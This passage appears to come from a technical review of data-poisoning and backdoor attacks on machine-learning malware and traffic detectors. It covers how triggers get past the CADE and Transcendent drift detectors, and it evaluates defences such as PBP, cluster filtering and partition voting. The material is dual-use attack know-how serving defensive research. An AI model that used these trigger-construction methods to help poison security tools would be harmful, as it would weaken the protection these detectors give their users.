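CADE's developers assumed that nobody had poisoned the training data, and left attacks on CADE to future work. Yang, Lie and Papernot studied poisoning with two datasets. Their Android data had 45,489 AndroZoo apps from 2019 for training and 4,103 from February 2020 for later selection, each with 16,978 binary features. Their Windows data, from the timestamped BODMAS collection, had 22,306 programs for training and 6,212 for selection. The attacker could change only 17 of each program's 2,381 features.

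The defender in this study runs a neural-network classifier together with CADE or Transcendent. In most of the tests, an analyst examines the month's 500 most drifted samples and blocks any malware among them. A malicious app with the trigger therefore succeeds only if both the classifier labels it harmless and its drift score keeps it out of those 500. Reviewing 500 apps is a lot for AndroZoo, where they make up 12% of the month's total.

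The attacker knows the features and a random 10% of the training data, but doesn't have full access to the defender's models. The attacker trains a substitute model on this data and uses it to compute one trigger for all malware. The substitute can be a classifier, where the trigger moves malware towards the verdict "harmless", or an autoencoder like CADE's, where it moves malware towards the centre of the harmless class. The attacker can only increase feature values, since lowering them might break the program.

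Yang, Lie and Papernot used the same triggers for evasion and for clean-label poisoning. In the poisoning tests, the attacker adds the trigger to harmless apps, the analyst correctly labels them harmless, and the defender retrains both the classifier and the drift detector on them. The defender adds only the most drifted samples to the training set, so the harmless apps with the trigger have to look unusual before retraining. Malware with the same trigger then has to look ordinary after retraining.

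### Little resistance from the classifier

The next table shows how often the classifier alone labelled AndroZoo malware containing the trigger as harmless. Each figure is an average of 30 runs, and the ranges cover three substitute models.

| Features the attacker could add | No poisoning | 4,000 poisoned apps |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71–72% | 87–88% |
| 200 | 95–98% | 99.7–99.9% |
| 500 | 95–99% | 99.6–99.98% |

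With the largest triggers, even 500 poisoned apps gave a success rate above 99%. If the defender balanced the classes by repeating malware samples until the classes were the same size, 500 poisoned apps made up about 0.6% of the training set and 4,000 made up nearly 5%.

Most of this success came from evasion, since a trigger of up to 500 features already hid about 95% or more of malware from a clean classifier. Poisoning could add only a few percentage points. It helped more with 50 features, raising the success rate by about 16 percentage points. On BODMAS, poisoning did not always help. The largest triggers from one substitute autoencoder fooled the clean classifier 95.6% of the time and the poisoned one 91.3%.

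The classifier had even trained on the malware used in these tests, but without the trigger. Yang, Lie and Papernot found similar evasion results with newer malware.

### Why stronger attacks could fail against CADE

Making the attack stronger could lower its success rate against CADE and the classifier together. For evasion on AndroZoo, letting the attacker add up to 100 features instead of 50 reduced the combined success rate with two of the three substitutes. The rate could rise again when the attacker was allowed to add 200 features and choose them from a longer list, so the choice of features mattered as well as their number.

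Larger changes can push malware well past the classifier's boundary but leave it looking unlike any training sample, and CADE's embedding then places it far from the centre of the harmless class. This happened more often with triggers computed on a substitute classifier, without regard to that centre. Triggers computed on a substitute autoencoder are designed to move malware towards the centre, and their success rate fell more slowly as the changes grew.

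Adding more poisoned samples could also reduce the attack's combined success against the classifier and drift detector. Yang, Lie and Papernot attribute this to crowding in the embedding. The contrastive loss pulls all harmless apps together, including the poisoned ones, but the reconstruction loss requires the autoencoder to tell them apart. An embedding of only eight numbers may not have enough room near the harmless centre for thousands of poisoned apps. The autoencoder then learns to place samples with the trigger farther out, where CADE is more likely to flag them.

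The measured distances only partly support this explanation. The table shows the average distance between samples with the trigger and the harmless centre, for the smallest and largest numbers of poisoned samples (100 and 1,000 for BODMAS, 500 and 4,000 for AndroZoo). Distances can be compared only within a cell, because each autoencoder has its own scale.

| Data and size of CADE's embedding | Trigger from substitute classifier | Trigger from small substitute autoencoder |
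|---|---|---|
| BODMAS, 8 numbers | 1.77 → 1.67 | 1.15 → 2.33 |
| BODMAS, 128 numbers | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.63 → 0.59 |
| AndroZoo, 8 numbers | 1.03 → 0.87 | 1.88 → 1.98 |
| AndroZoo, 128 numbers | 0.79 → 0.89 | 1.72 → 2.39 |

The BODMAS results for the substitute autoencoder fit the crowding explanation well, since the distance doubled in the small embedding and did not grow in the large one. On AndroZoo, however, the distance grew more in the large embedding, while crowding should have the opposite effect. Triggers from the substitute classifier mostly did not end up farther away as the poisoning increased. Crowding is therefore plausible for triggers that aim at the harmless centre, but it doesn't explain all the results.

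### Why Transcendent behaves differently

In the main tests, Transcendent used the same kind of embedding as CADE. It drew a straight boundary between the two classes in the embedding and treated samples far from the boundary, on the correct side, as typical of their class. Under this rule, even a very unusual app can count as typical.

In a simplified example, the embedding is a line with the boundary at 0, malware on the left and all harmless apps between 4 and 6. A trigger moves a malicious app to 12. CADE flags the app because it is 7 from the harmless centre at 5, much farther than any real harmless app. In Transcendent, the p-value for "harmless" is 1 because every known harmless app is closer to the boundary than this app. If no known malware is as far to the right, the p-value for "malicious" is as low as it can be, and Transcendent gives the app the best possible score.

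In line with this, large triggers from the substitute classifier could achieve higher combined success against Transcendent than triggers from substitute autoencoders. Adding more poisoned samples could still reduce success, as it did with CADE, which is to be expected if the embedding causes the drop.

Yang, Lie and Papernot also tested a version of Transcendent that used the classifier's last hidden layer instead of a separate embedding. On BODMAS, evasion succeeded much more often against this version. They point out that the classifier's training doesn't force harmless and malicious samples far apart in that layer. When the drift detector reuses the layer, a trigger that misleads the classifier also moves the sample in the space where the detector measures it. A separately trained detector gives the attacker a second problem to solve, but it may also flag changes that don't affect the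 classifier.

### How much protection to expect

These results don't prove that CADE stops poisoning, because the attacker can respond to the drop in success by using a smaller trigger or fewer poisoned samples. Finding the best size may be hard without access to the deployed detector, but the attacker doesn't need the best size for some malware to get through.

The experiments also gave the attacker several advantages. Every sample added during retraining was poisoned, whereas a real selection would also contain ordinary drifted apps. Yang, Lie and Papernot did this to isolate the effect of poisoning, and assumed that the drift detector would choose the poisoned apps. An analyst adding 500 apps a month would take eight months to add 4,000, even if the attacker had supplied all of them.

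The AndroZoo tests also assumed that the attacker could set any of the 16,978 features to 1. *Jigsaw Puzzle* found usable code for only about a fifth of its features. No harmless app in its data had anywhere near 500 features, so counting features would probably expose an app with 500 added ones. The BODMAS tests were more realistic because they allowed changes to only 17 features, but they too edited feature vectors instead of building programs.

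A smaller uncertainty is how Yang, Lie and Papernot calculated CADE's drift scores. Their printed formula divides by a multiple of the median distance, whereas the original divides by the median absolute deviation (MAD). If they used the printed formula, their ranking of drifted samples could differ somewhat from the original CADE's.

Other drift detectors examine a whole stream of data instead of scoring each sample. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that common detectors of this kind can miss drift that follows certain patterns. They may also miss clean-label poisoning. Some raise an alarm when the error rate rises, but a model can correctly classify harmless apps that contain a trigger, so the error rate may not rise. Others compare the distribution of new data with that of old data, and a few poisoned samples may go unnoticed among many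 that have drifted naturally.

### Telling a trigger from ordinary drift

If a drift detector flags both, the defender still has to separate new data worth learning from data that an attacker has prepared. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, tried to do this by adding noise. They assume the worst case, in which the model already contains a backdoor. Their method repeatedly replaces some of an input's most influential features, as ranked by SHAP, with values from random training samples. It then calculates

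change = 100 × |*s*_noise − *s*₀| / |*s*₀|,

where *s*₀ is the model's raw score for "malicious" on the original input and *s*_noise is the average score with noise. Suppose malicious traffic with a trigger scores −4, which the model reads as harmless. If noise damages the trigger and the average score rises to +5, the change is 9/4, or 225%. Yudin and colleagues expected inputs with a trigger to change most, drifted inputs to change less, and familiar inputs to change least.

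STRIP, one of the defences that failed against *Jigsaw Puzzle*, looks for the opposite signal, unusually stable predictions. The two ideas are compatible because STRIP relies on the trigger surviving changes to the input, while the noise here is meant to break the trigger.

For the intrusion detector, Yudin and colleagues turned the bytes of each session in the USTC-TFC traffic data into a small image. They added a 100-byte trigger to 5% of the harmless training examples, using Severi and colleagues' strategies. They put the trigger only in the packets' payloads, which kept the headers valid but did not guarantee that the receiving program could still parse the message. To imitate drift, they left one application or botnet out of training each time. They trained 12 models and kept the eight in which the backdoor worked more than 75% of the time.

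In a model that had never seen Gmail traffic, replacing 100 bytes changed scores by about 225% for inputs with the trigger, about 150% for Gmail and 25% to 75% for familiar traffic. In a model that had never seen the Tinba botnet, inputs with the trigger still stood out, but Tinba looked no different from familiar traffic. The best cut-off for rejecting inputs was between 140% and 160%. Gmail's average change is in the middle of that range, so a filter with such a cut-off might reject much of the new harmless traffic that retraining is supposed to include.

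DUBIOUS, an earlier method by two of the same researchers, did worse on new traffic. It detected 96% of inputs with a trigger but was wrong on 32% of all inputs, mostly because it rejected harmless traffic. Its error rate rose to 72% on the withheld Gmail traffic.

The drift in the network test was fairly mild, since the models usually classified the withheld traffic correctly. The Android test was harder. Yudin and colleagues represented drift with malware from very small families left out of training, and the classifier did little better than guessing on these apps. The test used 152,188 AndroZoo apps from 2015 and 2016, 10,000 of Drebin's features, and a 30-feature trigger in 2% of the training data. The backdoor worked 59% to 73% of the time.

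Scores again changed most for apps with the trigger, then for drifted apps. CADE could not separate the two groups, because both were scattered throughout its embedding. But Yudin and colleagues give no detection rate for Android, so it is unclear how many apps with the trigger their method would catch, or how many drifted apps it would wrongly reject. They describe their results as preliminary.

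One reason for caution is that the noise came from a different source in each test. The network test took replacement values from malicious traffic, while the Android test took them from harmless apps because all the drifted apps were malware. A defender facing unknown drift would not know which to use. The percentage change can also mislead when the original score is close to zero. A change from 0.1 to 0.5 counts as 400%, although both scores are uncertain, and drifted apps often receive such scores.

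The method is also better suited to protecting a deployed model than to cleaning its training data. Noise can reveal a trigger only if the model already responds to it, so the method cannot detect the first poisoned apps. It may also miss later ones, because they are harmless. Breaking the trigger in malware can flip the verdict to "malicious", but a harmless app should still be classified as benign without its trigger.

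## Removing a backdoor from a malware classifier after training

Noise can expose some inputs that carry a trigger, but it leaves the backdoor in the model. A defender usually knows neither the trigger nor which training examples came from the attacker. Spelter and colleagues could repair their traffic model by fine-pruning because they had already found the trigger, while MNTD can at best flag a model as suspicious. Without the trigger, a defender can try to repair the trained network, or filter the training data and retrain. A defender can also train a detector from the start so that a few bad examples have limited effect.

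Someone who bought a detector may have no training data to filter. Nguyen and colleagues designed PBP (post-training backdoor purification) for this situation. It requires only the network and a small set of clean examples.

### How PBP looks for the backdoor

PBP is based on how a backdoor trigger shifts a network's activations, the outputs of its individual neurons. Nguyen and colleagues trained one clean and one backdoored network on EMBER, the dataset of Windows programs. To find the neurons that mattered most to the backdoor, they measured how much the error on triggered malware fell when they removed each one. In the backdoored network, the trigger shifted these neurons' activations, and the shift grew from layer to layer until the network classified the malware as harmless. The clean network showed no such shift.

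A defender without the trigger can't repeat that measurement, so PBP uses an indirect one. It trains a new network on the clean examples with two aims, to classify them correctly and to imitate the suspect network's activations. The loss is

*L* = *L*_class + α Σ (‖μ − μ′‖ + ‖σ² − σ′²‖), summed over the layers,

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of a layer's activations in the suspect network, μ′ and σ′² are those in the new one, and α sets the weight of the imitation. PBP then marks the 5% of neurons with the largest gradients, meaning those whose weights affect this loss most, and discards the new network.

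Next, PBP adds random noise to the suspect network's weights and retrains it on the clean examples. The retraining alternates ordinary updates, which move each weight in the direction that reduces the error, with updates that move the marked neurons' weights in the opposite direction. For a weight of 0.80, a gradient of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary update gives 0.75 and a reversed one gives 0.85. The reversed updates disrupt what the marked neurons compute, and the ordinary updates restore the behavior needed to classify the clean examples. The ordinary updates do little to restore the network's response to the trigger, because the clean examples don't contain it.

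Nguyen and colleagues prove that the weights converge if the learning rate is small enough. They don't prove that the backdoor is gone, so the evidence that PBP works is experimental. The new network is never given the trigger, so some of the marked neurons may be important for ordinary classification rather than for the backdoor.

### PBP compared with other fine-tuning

The tests covered the general clean-label backdoor on EMBER and the selective backdoor from *Jigsaw Puzzle* on AndroZoo apps. The selective backdoor was tested only for the Kuguo family and with edited feature vectors. In the main tests, the clean set was a tenth the size of the training set, or roughly 60,000 Windows programs and 10,000 Android apps.

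Nguyen and colleagues compared PBP with five simpler fine-tuning methods. Some retrain all the weights or only the last layer, and others first reset part of the network. FST (feature shift tuning) pushes the last layer's weights away from their original values. The table gives attack success rates.

| Data and poisoning rate | Before repair | Retraining all weights | Best of the other four | PBP |
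|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER, 0.5% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 99.3% | 17.8% |
| EMBER, 1% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 15.4% |
| EMBER, 2% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 17.8% |
| EMBER, 5% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 17.6% |
| AndroZoo, 0.5% | 82.9% | 81.5% | 70.4% | 3.8% |
| AndroZoo, 1% | 99.9% | 100% | 97.1% | 13.3% |
| AndroZoo, 2% | 99.5% | 100% | 0.01% | 4.7% |
| AndroZoo, 5% | 99.7% | 100% | 1.9% | 0.9% |

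PBP was the only method that worked in every row, but it was not always the best. On AndroZoo at a poisoning rate of 2%, FST nearly eliminated the backdoor and kept accuracy at 98.6%, compared with 96.6% for PBP.

The EMBER results are hard to interpret because the trigger also got 70% of malware past a clean network. Removing the backdoor perfectly would therefore leave a success rate of about 70%, but PBP reduced it to between 15% and 18%. The repaired network must have come to flag files as malware more readily than a clean one. Its accuracy fell from about 99.0% to 96.5%, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute PBP's loss of accuracy to false alarms. A useful control would be to lower a clean network's alarm threshold until it raised as many false alarms as the repaired one, then measure how much triggered malware it caught. The Android result is better evidence that PBP removes the backdoor,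 since the clean network there caught almost all triggered malware.

### Clean examples and false alarms

*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) notes that removing backdoors blindly often makes a model perform worse. On AndroZoo, PBP lowered accuracy by nearly two percentage points. About 90% of those apps are harmless, so if all the additional errors were false alarms, the detector flagged an additional 2% or so of the harmless apps. On a phone with 41 apps, the average that Arp and colleagues used, that would be almost one more false alarm.

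PBP still stopped the Android backdoor with a clean set 1% the size of the training set (fewer than 1,000 apps). The attack success rate was at most 4%, but accuracy fell to between 91.3% and 95.7%. A detector that labeled every app harmless would have had an accuracy of about 90%. Larger clean sets mainly improved accuracy. Averaged over the four poisoning rates, accuracy rose from 93.5% with the 1% set to 96.8% with the 10% set, while the attack success rate varied between 2% and 12% without a steady trend. After repairs with the 10% set, another 20 rounds of ordinary training recovered 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points of accuracy, but in one case also raised the attack success rate from 3.8% to 5.7%.

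The clean set also has to include varied malware and enough of it. When the malware came from only three families, the backdoor still worked every time. With about 30 families, its success rate was 0.6%. The success rate was 49% when the set had one malicious app for every 100 harmless ones, and 0.1% when it had four per 100.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the examples used for the repair are free of the trigger, which correct labels do not guarantee. If 1% of a training set carries the trigger and the defender takes 1,000 of its apps at random for the repair, about ten of them will carry it. Nguyen and colleagues leave the effect of such contamination to future work.

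The defender also can't tell whether the repair worked. Nguyen and colleagues recommend values for α and the amount of noise based on measured attack success rates, but measuring those requires the trigger. PBP works only on neural networks, so it can't repair gradient-boosted models or Drebin's linear model.

### Filtering before training

The 2024 filter by Severi and colleagues, described earlier for network traffic, works with any type of model and requires no trusted examples, but the defender must have all the training data and train several models.

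The filter gradually accepts the clusters that its model predicts best, because poisoned clusters are hard to predict from clean data. In one traffic test, adding any single clean cluster to the training data hardly improved predictions for the poisoned cluster. Testing every cluster separately would require training hundreds of models, so the filter adds 5% of the clusters at a time.

For Windows malware, Severi and colleagues clustered a tenth of the EMBER data by its 16 most informative features to protect a gradient-boosting model. As with traffic, they compared discarding the last 20% of clusters, discarding clusters with an unusual change in loss, and replacing suspicious values. The table gives the attack success rates for triggers whose feature values were chosen independently, averaged over two trigger strategies with two runs each.

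| Poisoning rate | No defence | Discard last 20% | Discard by change in loss | Replace values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 24.5% | 6.2% | 5.6% | 25.7% |
| 1% | 34.3% | 7.0% | 6.5% | 25.1% |
| 2% | 59.4% | 21.0% | 6.4% | 68.2% |
| 4% | 98.7% | 6.2% | 7.0% | not reported |

Discarding clusters by their change in loss worked best here. It also cut the success rate of triggers that blended in with harmless programs from as much as 49% to below 2%. On network traffic, however, the full trigger still succeeded 30% to 53% of the time with this method at poisoning rates of 0.5% or more. Discarding the last 20% almost eliminated the trigger's success there, so a defender would not know in advance which version to use.

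Severi and colleagues measured the loss of clean data by its effect on the model, not by counting discarded files. The false-positive rate was 2.0% to 2.1% when they discarded clusters and about 1.6% when they replaced values, so discarding causes about 400 more false alarms per 100,000 harmless programs than replacing values. They always keep the largest cluster, which usually holds at least half of the training set, so the clean data they lose comes from unusual harmless programs.

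The results are not directly comparable with PBP's because the models and the versions of the attack differ. A company that still has its training data could try both PBP and the filter, but someone who has only the finished network cannot use the filter.

An attacker who knows about the filter could mix important features with unimportant ones, so that the poisoned examples no longer form a cluster in the features the filter examines. Severi and colleagues expect this to also weaken the attack, but did not test it. The filter also accepts everything labelled malicious without checking it, so it is vulnerable to label spoofing with harmless files.

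### Partition and vote

A certified defence comes with a mathematical guarantee. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on that example's contents, so adding one example can't move another to a different part.

Suppose 1,000 models judge an app, and 700 vote "malicious" and 300 "harmless". An example that an attacker inserts into the training data reaches only one model, so it can change at most one vote. Each changed vote reduces the lead by two. After 199 changes the vote is 501 to 499, and the verdict stands. The 200th change produces a tie, which Levine and Feizi resolve in favour of the class with the lower number. If 0 means harmless and 1 means malicious, the tie makes the app "harmless", so the guarantee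 covers 199 inserted examples. In general, it covers

⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *e*) / 2⌋

insertions or removals, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, *e* is 1 if a tie goes against the winner and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Altering an existing example counts as one removal and one insertion, so the same vote withstands only 99 altered examples.

The defender doesn't have to find the trigger or have any trusted data. However, each model learns from very little data. The next table shows Levine and Feizi's results for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The last column gives the number of insertions or removals that at least half of the test images withstand.

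| Data | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Using more parts raises the highest possible guarantee, which is half the number of models, but it also makes the models worse and the votes closer. For the photographs, the second effect was stronger.

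Malware detectors would face the same problem. The training set in *Jigsaw Puzzle* held about 100,000 apps, of which the attacker supplied about 100. If the set were split into 1,000 parts, each model would learn from about 100 apps, only about ten of them malicious, although the dataset covers 400 malware families. At least 601 of the 1,000 models would have to classify an app as malicious to guarantee that 100 inserted apps could not change the result.

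Levine and Feizi tested their method only on images. Severi and colleagues rule out certified defences for security tools because these tools must keep false alarms low and often have too few malicious examples to split into subsets, but they did not test such a defence on malware or traffic. A related method, Nested Training, also trains models on different subsets and uses those models to clean the data. Other researchers have applied it to traffic and malware classifiers, but Severi and colleagues say it requires a lot of computation and reduces accuracy.

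The guarantee also applies to one prediction at a time. A second app with a vote of 510 to 490 withstands only nine insertions, so no single figure covers the whole detector. A stable verdict can also be wrong. Later versions improve the guarantee but still give it separately for each prediction. They include *Run-Off Election* (2023) and the method in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), which uses each example in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, partition and vote is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

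*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee from voting protects against a backdoor only if the trigger does not already fool models trained on clean data. The EMBER trigger in the PBP tests fooled a network trained on clean data 70% of the time, and in those cases the guarantee would only preserve the wrong verdict.

A patient attacker can also exceed the limit, because it applies to the total number of poisoned examples in the training set, however long they took to arrive. An attacker who adds 20 apps a month, as in the earlier retraining example, exceeds 199 in the tenth month unless the defender discards old data.

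If the attacker can change only labels, the guarantee becomes much stronger. All the models can then learn general features from the complete dataset without using its labels, and each uses its own part only for labels. With 1,000 parts, this version classified 89.0% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and for at least half of them, the classification was guaranteed to hold against 392 changed labels. This guarantee suits the AndroVenom simulation, in which Lan and colleagues changed labels in a fixed set of apps, but it suits the real attack less well because a real attacker also adds files.

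### Which attacks the tests covered

The next table shows which attacks the PBP, filtering and partition studies included.

| Attack | PBP | Filtering | Partition and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| General clean-label backdoor | Windows feature vectors | Windows feature vectors and traffic | Guarantee calculated for images |
| Backdoor for one malware family | One Android family | Not tested | Not tested |
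| Trigger in working Android apps | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wrong labels | Not tested | Not tested | Guarantee calculated for images |
| New poison at each retraining | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The selective backdoor would be an informative test for the filter because it needs only about 0.1% poisoned data and its triggers may include features outside the small set that the filter examines. The most useful next test for PBP would be a trigger built from real code. Such triggers often had many more features than the edited ones and also hid other malware, so they may affect different neurons.

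### Official guidance on training data

Government advice puts more weight on keeping poisoned data out than on repairing models. The US National Security Agency (NSA), the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide that covers the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and drift. CISA announced the guide on 22 May in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) and encouraged defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

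The guide covers AI systems in general and gives no success rates for its measures, but several apply directly to malware and traffic detectors.

| Measure | Use for these detectors | Evidence from the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Record where data came from | Lets a company limit or remove one supplier's files | No measurements |
| Hashes and digital signatures | Reveal changes made after collection | No measurements; a file poisoned before upload would pass |
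| Anomaly detection | Finds unusual poisoned examples | An isolation forest found rare-value triggers but missed most that blended in |
| Data filtering | Removes suspicious groups of examples | Worked on EMBER; less reliable on traffic |
| Several models that vote | Limits each example's influence if the models learn from different data | Guarantees calculated for images |
| Removing near-duplicates | Could stop label spoofing with many copies of one file | Suggested but not measured |

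For data from the web, the guide also recommends trusting an item only if many sources agree on it, so that an attacker would have to corrupt many of them. Antivirus voting follows the same principle, but some engines copy others, so their votes are not all independent.

The advice on drift is the hardest to apply. NSA and its partners say that gradual changes more likely indicate drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones more likely indicate an attack. But slow poisoning, such as the attack that Rubinstein and colleagues spread over several weeks, is designed to look gradual, and a backdoor may cause no visible change until someone uses the trigger. Drift can also be abrupt, as when the Mecor ransomware appeared, and the guide itself lists a new type of malware as a cause of drift. An operator who followed the rule literally could therefore mistake slow poisoning for drift and a new malware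 family for poisoning.
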